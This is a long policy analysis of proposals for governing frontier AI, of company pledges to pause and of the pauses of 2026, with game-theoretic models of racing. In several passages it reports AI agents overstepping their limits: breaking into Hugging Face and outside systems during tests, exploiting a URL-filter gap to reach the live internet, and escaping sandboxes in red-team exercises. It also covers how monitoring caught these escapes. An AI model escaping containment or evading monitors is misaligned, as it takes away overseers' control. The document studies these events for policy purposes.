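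Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, prefers a standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that polices American stockbrokers under government oversight. TechCentral reports that AI companies would fund the body and independent technical experts would hold most of the seats on its board. Companies would at first volunteer their models for review up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved effective, a frontier model from any country would have to pass them before it could be deployed in the United States. Hassabis would exempt start-ups and academic systems. His rules would apply to deployment, so they would not have covered the tests in which OpenAI's prototype broke into Hugging Face.

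OpenAI published its own plan, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), on the day Trump signed his order. Under the plan, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government testing centre in the Commerce Department, would evaluate the most capable models before public release. CAISI could recommend safeguards but could not block a model, and if it missed its deadline the developer could go ahead. The developer would have to publish the findings and its response, and this publicity would be the main pressure on a developer that ignored a bad report. OpenAI argues that democratic governments must ultimately set the rules, yet under its plan the developer still decides whether to release the model.

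Ball's private certifiers, who would check developers' claims about their safeguards, could embarrass a company but not stop it.

*The FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) combines private assessors with a government stop order. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in July. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would license the assessors. The biggest developers would each have to retain an assessor and let it see unredacted records. The assessor would report at least every six months on internal use as well as releases. An assessor that found an "imminent catastrophic risk" would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend development, deployment or internal use. The bill defines a catastrophe much as Anthropic's draft does, with the same thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion.

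| Design | Who decides | Who pays | What it can block | Who hears appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei's agency | A federal agency | Taxpayers, unless Congress sets fees | Training, internal use and release | Federal courts |
| Anthropic's draft bill | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | Developers may pay the evaluators | A model that poses an imminent risk | Higher courts |
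| Hassabis's standards body | A board with a majority of independent experts | AI companies | At first nothing, later deployment in the US | Unsettled; FINRA's decisions go to a federal regulator, then to the courts |
| OpenAI's blueprint | The developer, after a government evaluation | Taxpayers, for the evaluation | Nothing | Nobody, as there is no refusal |
| Frontier Act | The Secretary of Commerce | Developers, for the assessors | Development, deployment and internal use | A Commerce Department hearing, then federal courts |
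| Ball's private certifiers | The developer, after a private check | Probably the developers | Nothing | Nobody, as there is no refusal |

The Frontier Act is the most detailed of these, which makes its gaps easier to find. A developer needs an assessor only if, over three years, it has had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development. A company that spent $20 billion on a model it used only internally, and sold nothing, would not need one. The secretary could still suspend its work, but would first have to learn of the danger from someone other than an assessor. *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office* criticises the bill for letting the under secretary raise its thresholds but not lower them. Fathom (2026), a non-profit that promotes private verification, supports the bill but wants the government to be able to make companies fix problems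 before a catastrophe is imminent.

Congress may not pass any of these plans. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reports that in September Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and perhaps a vote in December. Senators were discussing a separate bill that might involve federal courts when the government wants to block a model. But Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) reports that Trump thinks existing powers are adequate, which suggests that he wouldn't sign new rules. On the same day he called the claim that AI will destroy the world a "hoax", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

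### Capture by industry and abuse by government

A regulator is captured when it serves the companies it is supposed to control. The AI companies would fund Hassabis's body, which creates an obvious risk of capture. TechCentral relays a warning from Tom Wheeler, a former head of the US communications regulator, that a process limited to the companies "solves the companies' problems" while letting governments appear to act. An independent majority on the board would help, but the body would still depend on the companies for its money, access to models and many of its recruits.

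Private assessors have the same weakness if a developer can choose which one to hire. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* praises the bill for using the industry's specialists and competition among them. Competition should produce better tests if developers want to find problems, but a developer about to release a model may want an assessor who finds none. Anthropic's draft forbids tying an evaluator's payment to the result, but an evaluator who reports problems may still lose the next contract.

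Under the Frontier Act, an assessor can lose its licence if models it has verified turn out not to have been safe enough. This is a good rule, but it may take a long time to work. An assessor that approved a company with a 1% chance of causing a disaster each year would have about a 90% chance of going ten years without one. The bill also protects licensed assessors from nearly all lawsuits over catastrophes. It would be better for the under secretary to assign an assessor to each developer and pay it from a levy on all developers.

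Moving the decision into government reduces the companies' influence but makes it easier for politicians to interfere. Political abuse is in one way worse than capture by companies, because a captured regulator lets dangerous models through, while an abusive government might do that for its friends and also block its critics' safe models. But companies always have a reason to seek influence over their regulator, and only some governments will abuse their power.

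Courts protect much better against abuse than against capture, because a company will appeal a refusal but not a lenient approval. The Frontier Act's emergency section lets nobody appeal if an assessor reports an imminent catastrophe and the secretary does nothing. States could do little to fill the gap, because the bill would bar them from imposing new duties on developers concerning transparency, audits and incident reports for catastrophic risks. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names the California, New York and Illinois safety laws as targets. A simple remedy would be to require the secretary to answer each referral in writing within a few days and send the answer to Congress.

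### A president who wants a critic's model refused

Suppose the head of an AI company criticises the president, and the president then wants officials to refuse to authorise the company's new model. The model is no more dangerous than one a rival already sells.

Under current practice, the president could easily delay a company's model. An official could ask the company to wait, without giving a reason, and mention what happened to Anthropic. If the company refused, the Commerce Department could try export controls again. The company could sue, but it might not know which power the government claimed to be using, and a model can lose much of its value during a court case.

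Amodei's agency would offer more protection, because it would have to apply published criteria and defend a refusal in court. That protection would depend heavily on whether the president could dismiss the agency's head. Congress could give the head a fixed term, but since 2020 the Supreme Court has narrowed Congress's power to protect such officials from dismissal. A president might therefore be able to pressure the head into refusing a company, which would then have to challenge the refusal in court.

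The judge in Anthropic's draft bill is a better safeguard, because the president can't dismiss a federal judge. Before it could stop the model, the Commerce Department would have to explain why this model posed an imminent risk when the rival's didn't. In a real emergency, however, agents might do great damage while officials prepared their papers. The law could instead let an official stop a model for 72 hours and require a judge's approval to extend the halt. The president could then harm the critic for at most three days without persuading a judge.

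If Hassabis's standards body held these powers, the president would have to pressure its board instead of giving an order, and most board members would have no obvious reason to comply. But the critic's competitors would help fund the body, and they might be happy to see the model delayed. The president could also ignore the board and use the government's export-control powers, which, as TechCentral points out, a standards body would leave untouched.

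Neither OpenAI's blueprint nor Ball's system of certifiers would give the president the power to refuse permission for a release. CAISI could write an unfair report or work slowly, but the company could publish its reply and release the model when the deadline passed. The company could also release a dangerous model in this way. Export controls would remain available under these proposals too.

The Frontier Act guards against presidential pressure better in the long run than in the first few weeks. A president who wanted an order would press the Secretary of Commerce, whom any president can dismiss. The secretary could issue a provisional order lasting up to 45 days on a preliminary determination, without a technical assessment or the under secretary's agreement. The company could ask for a hearing at which the secretary would have to justify the order, but the secretary would choose the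 hearing officer.

No court could lift the provisional order on ordinary grounds, though the bill preserves claims that the section itself, or the secretary's authority, violates the Constitution. A company that thought officials were punishing it for criticism would be challenging the order, not the section, so its claim might have to wait. If the secretary let the order lapse without issuing a final one, a court might never examine it. Fable 5 was off the market for 19 days in June, and a similar suspension could easily end before a judge could review it. For a company that releases a new flagship every 120 days, 45 days is more than a third of a model's time as its best product.

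After that, the president's position gets much worse. To keep the model off the market, the secretary would have to issue a final order based on written findings and publish it with any secrets redacted. A federal court could then strike it down as arbitrary, and a similar model still on sale elsewhere would weaken the government's case. The secretary couldn't issue another provisional order on the same facts. Letting a judge review provisional orders after one week would remove most of the remaining opportunity for abuse. This would reduce safety only slightly, because the order could stay in force during the review.

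The Frontier Act also deals with export controls, which most of the other designs leave alone. It would make its emergency orders the only way for any federal official, "including the President", to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A company could sue over any attempt to use another power for that purpose. This is probably the best protection in the bill, but a president could avoid it by giving a different reason. The Defense Department has already tried to label Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after a contract dispute, and the bill would not stop a president from using that label against a critic on other grounds.

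## What companies have promised about pausing, and what they did

A company can stop its own work without a court order or an act of Congress, and it usually learns about a problem before any official does. A voluntary pause is a halt that a company imposes on itself and is free to lift. Every publicly known halt to frontier training in 2026 was voluntary. The US directive against Anthropic in June cut off users' access to two models but did not stop any training run.

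### Promises to pause and actual pauses

A company that talks about pausing may be making a promise about the future or describing something it has done. The promises and actions take four main forms:

- A threshold promise commits the company to stop if a model becomes too dangerous for its safeguards. A company that measures the danger itself can also decide that the model hasn't reached the threshold.
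- A matching promise commits the company to stop if its competitors do. It costs little to make and has no effect while every company waits for another to go first.
- A release delay keeps one finished model from customers, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview in April 2026. The company can still use the model itself.
- A training halt suspends one kind of training, such as reinforcement learning, while other work continues. Outsiders can hardly tell whether it is happening.

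A company can keep a threshold promise without pausing if its safeguards improve fast enough. OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra Critical on 1 September 2026 and began releasing it two days later. The release was consistent with its framework if the safeguards were good enough, and OpenAI itself judged whether they were.

### Promises made before 2026

In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They included most of the leading Western developers, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. Each company promised to set thresholds above which a model's risks would be intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds. Each chose its own thresholds, and nobody was responsible for checking whether a company had crossed one.

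Anthropic had made a similar promise in September 2023, in its *Responsible Scaling Policy*. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, and committed the company to hold back a model that was too risky until it had adequate safeguards. Anthropic also promised to "define ASL-4 by the time we reach ASL-3", so that it would know what the next level required before reaching it.

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model with ASL-3 protections. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* pointed out that the company's safety policy by then had capability thresholds for ASL-4, but not the detailed warning-sign tests promised in 2023. A spokesperson called the 2023 version outdated and referred to an October 2024 revision. Anthropic had published its changes, though its main list of them didn't mention this one. Anthropic seems to have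 followed the policy in force in 2025, but only because it had rewritten the 2023 promise before that promise would have applied.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known attempt to score companies on earlier commitments. It turned the eight commitments made to the White House in 2023 into a detailed scoring guide and applied it to what 16 companies had disclosed. The average score was just over 50%, and OpenAI scored highest at 83%. On protecting model weights from theft, the average was only 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. A company that protects its weights well but doesn't disclose how loses points under this method. None of the eight commitments was a promise to pause, so the scores are only indirect evidence of whether companies would keep one.

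### Anthropic's February rewrite

Anthropic made a much bigger change in the version of its policy that took effect on 24 February 2026, dropping the pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. The new policy relies on published safety roadmaps and on risk reports like the ones METR has reviewed.

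The argument is reasonable, since a company that stops developing AI loses most of its influence over how others develop it. But under the new condition, the pledge doesn't apply when a company is most tempted to carry on. Anthropic would also decide for itself whether its lead was significant. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that Amodei has said American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If a few months is not a significant lead, the pledge would hardly ever apply.

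OpenAI's 2025 framework already had a similar exception for competitors' behaviour. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI promised to respond to any unacceptable safety risk, "including by slowing or stopping" work on systems it could not sufficiently safeguard. That wording has no exception for competitors, but OpenAI decides which risks are unacceptable.

### Amodei's September essay and the White House accord

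By September Amodei was asking the whole industry to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) linked to an employees' letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, and named his goal after it. His reasons were that AI had become much better at helping to build its successors, and that the attack on Hugging Face had shown how a swarm of misaligned agents could behave. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm might take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

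Amodei saw little point in the pause that the Future of Life Institute called for in 2023. Models then could not act coherently on their own or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so researchers would have had little to study during the pause. He compared studying those models to experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. Current models misbehave in ways that researchers can examine, and he thinks extra time would now be well spent.

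Pacing, as he defines it, does not mean halting training. Companies would take enough time to make each model safe, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. He proposed three steps:

1. Every frontier company admits embedded evaluators.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

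Anthropic committed itself only to the first step. The second works much like a matching promise, because it depends on competitors agreeing.

Sam Altman replied the same day that he agreed and that OpenAI would also admit embedded evaluators, according to Financial Express' *‘We must slow the pace’* (2026). Elon Musk, whose company develops the Grok models, wrote that Amodei was right, but neither man promised in these replies to stop anything. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* adds that Musk thought research was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. If he is right, the most anyone can expect is a series of release delays, which would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face.

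Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed that a commercial race leads to bad outcomes but objected to letting the industry regulate itself. He noted that Amodei's company, Anthropic, was winning the race and preparing to go public. A slowdown that applies equally to everyone can benefit the leader by keeping the others behind. This is a good reason for someone other than Amodei to set the pace, but a weaker objection to a delay that Anthropic imposes only on itself, since that gives its competitors a chance to catch up.

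Mowshowitz calls the companies' promise to admit evaluators excellent, but thinks they are not giving evaluators the full access of an employee, partly because they have trade secrets to protect. This matters for pauses because an embedded evaluator is the person best placed to confirm that a company has stopped.

On 29 September President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026), the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. Amodei says the accord advocated steps similar to his embedded evaluators. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it is not legally enforceable. An auditor or a board committee might notice that a company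 should stop, but the company would still have to agree to do so.

### The pauses of 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI did more in 2026 than their written promises required. The table lists the pauses and delays they announced from August onwards.

| Company and date | Trigger | What stopped | What went on | Duration | Who outside could check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, announced 18 August | The attack on Hugging Face, and signs that Astra might be Critical | Reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release; the largest planned run | Smaller training runs, tests, other research and products | Two weeks; the largest run waited until 28 August | No known outside check |
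| Anthropic, announced 31 August | Break-ins by Claude models during tests | Riskier reinforcement learning environments; outside cybersecurity tests | Training that Anthropic considered essential | Several weeks | No known outside check |
| OpenAI, from 20 September | An agent in training reached the internet | The run involved, then all other training, testing and tool use by the most capable models | ChatGPT and the programming interface | Until 1 October | No known outside check |
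| OpenAI, 28 September | GPT-6.1 Astra did not reliably keep to its instructions | The model's planned October release | GPT-6 Astra stayed available | No end date | Anyone could see that it was not on sale, but not whether staff used it |
| Anthropic, 30 November | None; a precaution | Pretraining of the next model | Work other than that pretraining | At least six weeks | Embedded evaluators, if they see the training records |
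| Anthropic, 30 November | Each new model that advances the frontier | Use of that model to improve the capabilities of later ones | Other uses of the model | 14 days each time | Embedded evaluators, if they see records of internal use |

#### OpenAI in August

Immediately after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI stopped using its frontier models in research clusters for any work that could run code or reach the internet through tools. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company then restored a limited way to run code and went through the remaining jobs one at a time. The two-week halt to reinforcement learning was a separate measure. On 18 August, a significant number of Astra jobs were still waiting for more secure systems, and OpenAI was moving safety research to them first.

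OpenAI's *Pacing our model development* says that the two-week halt was not a pause on all research, training or products. That description is fair, and it shows how little an outsider can learn from the word "pause". OpenAI wrote about the halt after it had ended, so the public could not observe it as it happened.

The August post also set out the 30-minute limit for resolving serious alerts, a smaller promise that may prove more useful than the larger ones. On 27 June the on-call staff had advised that the test could continue after an alarm, whereas the new rule requires staff to stop if they are unsure.

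#### Anthropic in August

Anthropic stopped outside cybersecurity tests and suspended its riskier training environments (the simulated tasks a model practises on) after its models were found to have broken into outside systems during tests. Beijing Business Today reports that the company also moved about 150 product engineers to security and reliability work. This is a more convincing sign of seriousness than the halt alone, because those engineers would otherwise have been improving products that Anthropic sells.

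#### OpenAI in September

On 20 September an OpenAI agent was practising web searches in a supposedly offline copy of the web. It found a gap in the filter on internet addresses and used it to reach a public chatbot. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* quotes OpenAI's admission that it had assumed in its safety case that the model could not reach the live internet. OpenAI permanently ended that training run, although the reward signal had correctly penalised the agent's behaviour. It then paused all other training, testing and tool use by its most capable models until it had confirmed the repair and tested its defences again by attacking them.

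The company had improved its monitoring since July, when it took days to notice the attack on Hugging Face. This time, according to Beijing Business Today, the system raised an alert within 15 minutes and human reviewers received it three minutes later.

OpenAI used the pause to let teams of agents try to escape. According to results quoted in the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the agents found previously unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in OpenAI's setup of its own services, which let them get out of sandboxes, move between systems and reach the live internet. OpenAI found no easy route that would also have hidden the agents from its monitors. A short pause was evidently long enough to find and repair weaknesses, which answers at least part of Amodei's old question about what anyone would do with the time.

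OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, after a pause it counts as 11 days. The count apparently begins with the incident on 20 September, so the wider halt, which OpenAI decided on afterwards, was probably shorter. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) dates the company's statement about resuming to 23 October, so for about three weeks outsiders had no confirmation that training had restarted. OpenAI had set the condition for resuming and decided for itself that the condition was met.

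OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published during the pause, proposed requiring developers to have structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. A run without it would stop by default. OpenAI said it was still working towards full safety cases. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) states that by 18 November the company required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use, or from internal use to release. Everyone who may review and oversee these decisions belongs to OpenAI or to the board of the foundation connected with it.

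#### The release OpenAI cancelled

KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that OpenAI halted the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because of concerns its own researchers had raised. On 18 November OpenAI was still citing the model as an example of one it had held back. This kind of pause was costly because OpenAI had already paid to build the model and could not sell it. It was also the easiest kind for the public to verify, though the public could confirm only that the model was not on sale.

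#### Anthropic in November

Anthropic delayed the pretraining of its next model by six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said that no security incident had caused the delay and that he would extend it if safety had not improved enough by January. It is the only halt to training in the table that was not a response to an incident or bad test result.

The 14-day wait is the voluntary version of the legal waiting period that Amodei wants. Business Standard describes it as experimental. It rules out only research aimed at improving the capabilities of future models, so Anthropic could presumably sell the new model or use it for safety research during the wait. For a company that takes 120 days to build each model, the wait would lengthen the cycle by at most about 12%. Anthropic also decides for itself whether a model has advanced the frontier.

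### What the pauses cost

OpenAI wrote in August that the new safeguards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", without giving a figure. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports expert estimates of $4 million to $15 million for the computing cost of investigating the Hugging Face attack. That is cheap by the industry's standards, since a cluster of 100,000 chips at $2 an hour each would cost as much in one to three days.

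Monitoring probably costs more in the long run. OpenAI estimates that it adds roughly 20% to the computing needed for the model use it covers, and that expense continues for as long as the monitoring does.

The value of lost time is harder to estimate. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* says that the September pause came "at a real competitive cost", again without a figure. Amodei calls his own six-week delay substantial. If Anthropic led its closest rival by three months, six weeks would be almost half of that lead. Each week is also worth more now, because METR found that Anthropic improves its models about twice as fast as before. But starting pretraining six weeks late may delay the finished model by less than six weeks, because researchers can use the time to improve the data and the training methods.

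Investors did not seem worried by the delay. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, to $106.45. The company had been on the stock market for only 11 days and published new research the same day, so nobody can say how much the delay affected the price. Still, the rise suggests that fear of the stock market is a poor reason to refuse a pause of a few weeks.

### Pausing when a competitor is ahead

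So companies do stop, sometimes even when stopping hurts them. But most of these halts followed an incident, after which a company has good reasons to stop regardless of what it has promised. It has to find out what went wrong, and it faces lawsuits and angry politicians if the same thing happens again. Anthropic's November delay is better evidence of caution, but Karpf and others considered Anthropic the leader. Even under the weakened February policy, it might have been expected to pause while in the lead.

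OpenAI's September pause comes closest to showing what a company does when it is behind. Three days before the incident, Karpf had written that Anthropic was beating OpenAI at its own game, and OpenAI says it makes decisions about pausing without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards. But the pause lasted 11 days, which is too short for a company to lose its place, and OpenAI could hardly have carried on as normal after an agent had just got past its controls for the second time in three months.

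The public record also leaves out times when a company considered stopping and did not. Outsiders know about the decision to continue on 27 June only because the attack on Hugging Face led to an investigation. A company that paused after two of ten serious alarms would have the same public record as one that had only two and paused after both.

Anthropic and OpenAI have both made larger promises. Amodei wrote in November that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe it could not build AI safely. Mowshowitz replied that Amodei had not explained why he thought Anthropic would notice in time, or why it would then stop. OpenAI's leaders wrote on the same day that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future. OpenAI did propose perplexity as a basis for shared limits, but neither company tied its promise to a test result, so an outsider could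 not tell when either promise applied.

Anthropic will face a harder decision in January, when it must choose whether to begin pretraining. If a competitor has released a stronger model by then and Amodei still extends the delay, it will be the first clear case of a leading company choosing to prolong a pause while behind a competitor.

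## When a promise to pause holds and when it takes a law

Anthropic's decision in January will depend partly on what it expects its competitors to do, and their decisions will depend on what they expect Anthropic to do. Game theory, the mathematical study of such choices, helps explain when a promise to pause is enough.

### Two companies that can pause or race

Imagine two equally advanced companies, A and B, that must each decide whether to pause or race. If both pause, each gets a payoff of 3. If both race, each gets 1. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. The numbers are invented. The table gives A's payoffs in this case and in two variations. B's payoffs are the same with the names swapped.

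| What A does | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | 3 | 0 |
| A races | 4 | 1 |
| A races and pays a legal penalty of 2 | 2 | −1 |
| A races, and racing alone endangers A too | 2 | 1 |

If racing brings no penalty and no danger to A, A does better by racing whatever B does, because it gets 4 instead of 3 if B pauses and 1 instead of 0 if B races. The same is true for B, so both race and get 1 each, although each would get 3 if they both paused. Verification alone doesn't help here, since a company that knows its rival has stopped still gains by racing.

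A law that takes 2 from any company that races reverses this. Racing now yields 2 or −1, while pausing yields 3 or 0, so pausing is better whatever the other company does. With these numbers, the penalty works only if the authority catches more than half of the companies that race. The penalty also has to be large. The 3% maximum fine that the EU's AI Act sets for developers of general-purpose models would cost a company with $50 billion in sales $1.5 billion, which it might gladly pay for a bigger lead.

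Without the law, the payoff from racing alone might be only 2, because the racer also bears the danger. In that case, A should pause if B pauses. If B races, A should still race, since its payoff is 1 from racing and 0 from pausing. Mutual pausing is therefore stable once each company can verify that the other has stopped. Without verification, A should pause only if it thinks B is more than 50% likely to pause.

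Whether verified promises are enough therefore depends on how dangerous the companies think racing is. Some of their staff think it is very dangerous. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. *AI leaders beg* (2026), an Axios article reprinted by Ya Libnan, reports that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic think their most powerful internal models are no longer safe to release.

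But a company has to believe that its *own* racing is dangerous. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, suggests that each laboratory may think it is more careful than its competitors and conclude that it should keep going. A company with large computing commitments also has a lot to lose by stopping. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate that Anthropic entered computing agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026.

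A single unworried company can make a pause fail. If B values racing alone at 4, it will race whatever A does, and A will race in response. A pause is also less likely to hold in a larger group. If each of five rivals is 90% likely to keep its promise, independently of the others, there is a 59% chance that all five will. At 85% each, the chance is only 44%, and A should race if a single racer is enough to make its pause worthless.

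The game understates the chance that promises hold, because real companies make this choice repeatedly. If both companies would race forever after any cheating, a company that cheats in the original game gains 1 in the first round and loses 2 in every later one. Promises can then hold even between companies that don't fear the danger, if someone catches cheating quickly and a short lead isn't decisive. Recursive self-improvement makes the second condition harder to rely on.

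### Published models of the race

In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield treat safety as a collective action problem, in which everyone would gain from cooperation but each company expects to gain by defecting. They identify five things that make cooperation likelier:

- more trust that the others will cooperate;
- a larger gain when everyone cooperates;
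- a smaller loss for a company that cooperates alone;
- a smaller gain from exploiting the others;
- a larger loss when nobody cooperates.

Cutting the lone racer's payoff from 4 to 2 is an example of the fourth. The framework doesn't establish real companies' payoffs, so it can't show whether their promises would hold.

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman built a more formal model in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI, and each chooses how much safety to sacrifice for speed. The more safety the winner gave up, the more likely its AI is to cause a disaster. In this model, adding teams or making them more hostile to one another can increase the danger, especially when winning depends more on taking risks than on skill. The danger also rises as the teams learn more about one another's capabilities.

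The model doesn't include pauses or penalties, so it can't predict whether a pause would last. It does suggest that evaluators should tell a company's rivals whether the company has stopped, but preferably not how far ahead it is.

### Promises and public powers compared

| Question | Voluntary pause | Public power |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the trigger? | The company, which can rewrite it | Lawmakers or a regulator |
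| Who can lift the halt? | The company | The authority or a court |
| Who can check? | Outsiders whom the company admits | Inspectors with a legal right to enter |
| What does breaking it cost? | Reputation, and perhaps a lawsuit | Fines, a lost licence or prosecution |
| How fast can it act? | Within minutes, if staff are watching | Within hours in an emergency, but creating the power can take years |
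| How does it treat newcomers? | It binds only companies that promised | It binds every company the law covers, and may burden small ones |
| What if the decision-maker is wrong? | A needless pause hurts one company, but a wrong decision to continue can hurt anyone | A needless halt can stop the whole industry, and a wrong approval can endanger everyone |

A promise to pause can work faster than a law because a company's staff can stop a test before an official has heard of it, without waiting for legislation. They also usually understand the model better than a regulator would. In the eleven weeks after Amodei's September essay, OpenAI halted training and Anthropic delayed its own, while Congress passed no new AI law.

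The weaknesses of a promise to pause are mostly in checking and enforcement. Mondaq reports that Anthropic didn't submit Claude Mythos 5.1 to Britain's AI Security Institute for testing before its release, the first time this had happened with a major model. The institute could not require the company to do so. Ayobami (2025) writes in *Towards Enforceable Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* that one company's thresholds might require a pause while another's let a very similar model go ahead. A law can set the same threshold for both companies.

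*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) compares six ways of governing AI and calls voluntary commitments the weakest institutional design among them. Rost includes them because, in practice, they govern the most capable systems. He rates the accountability of American medical-device regulation as strong, partly because the Food and Drug Administration can order recalls and withdraw approval. These are one analyst's judgements, and most of the devices he considered are far simpler than a frontier model.

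If five companies each have an independent 10% chance of wrongly continuing work, the chance that at least one does so is 41%. If one company's mistake were enough for a catastrophe, a regulator that wrongly let work continue 20% of the time would be safer. But a regulator can also needlessly halt all five companies with one mistake, whereas the companies are unlikely to all stop by mistake at once. This is a good reason to use public powers for the worst dangers and leave everyday precautions to the companies.

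### Rivals who agree to slow down

The companies could try to ensure that they all pause by signing an agreement. Felstead describes a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous capabilities pauses work on it and notifies the other developers. The other developers then pause work on similar models while researchers investigate, and everyone resumes once the models meet agreed safety thresholds.

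A coordinated pause could be illegal in the United States. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits against its harm to competition, an approach called the rule of reason. But they condemn some agreements *per se*, meaning without considering the justification. Agreements between competitors to limit output are a standard example, and a coordinated pause looks very much like one.

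The antitrust risk depends on how the companies arrange the pause. A company that stops on its own has made no agreement, so it faces little risk under Section 1 of the Sherman Act. A formal pact carries the most risk. Felstead points out that the same features that would make a pact work would also help a plaintiff prove that an illegal agreement existed. These include firm commitments, notification, verification and penalties for cheating.

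Safety might not be a defence even under the rule of reason. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, the Supreme Court rejected engineers' argument that competitive bidding would lead to dangerous work. A court might be more sympathetic about AI, because the victims of a catastrophe would mostly be people who had never bought anything from the companies. But a company's lawyers would worry about years of litigation and triple damages.

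*The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that four consumers have already sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (the developer of Grok), alleging that the companies agreed to slow AI. The complaint relies on the companies' public statements, including praise for a competitor's essay. Such praise is weak evidence of a binding pact, but the suit gives companies a reason to say less to one another about slowing down.

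Amodei asked in September for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". AI companies seem to have sought more. According to Koenig (2026), in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, they approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reports an attempt in Congress to pass an exemption as part of a larger bill.

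Officials have been sceptical that AI laboratories need an antitrust exemption to cooperate on safety. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, as saying that genuine safety work needs no exemption because the law doesn't prohibit it. Stanley Woodward, who now runs the division, offered to meet any laboratory with a concern. OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, also saw no need for a waiver for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to discuss safety, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*.

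They are probably right about conversations. A 2014 Justice Department and Federal Trade Commission (FTC) policy on sharing cybersecurity information indicates that competitors can usually exchange technical details of threats and defences. But it doesn't settle whether they may agree on the pace of development or the date of a release. The companies have the better argument when they say current law is unclear about agreements to slow down.

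The antitrust agencies could clarify how the law applies without Congress. A March 2026 Lawfare article suggested that they issue guidance promising to judge good-faith safety research under the rule of reason. Companies can also ask the Justice Department to review a specific plan in advance. Neither step would stop a private lawsuit or bind state attorneys general. Felstead thinks the cleanest solution is a law that requires developers to stop at stated thresholds, because developers who obey a legal duty are not conspiring.

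### The charge of moat-digging

The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, says that regulation combined with an antitrust exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning that established companies are trying to keep competitors out. The combination could benefit them because regulation would make it harder for new companies to enter the market, and the exemption would let existing ones spend less on competing with each other.

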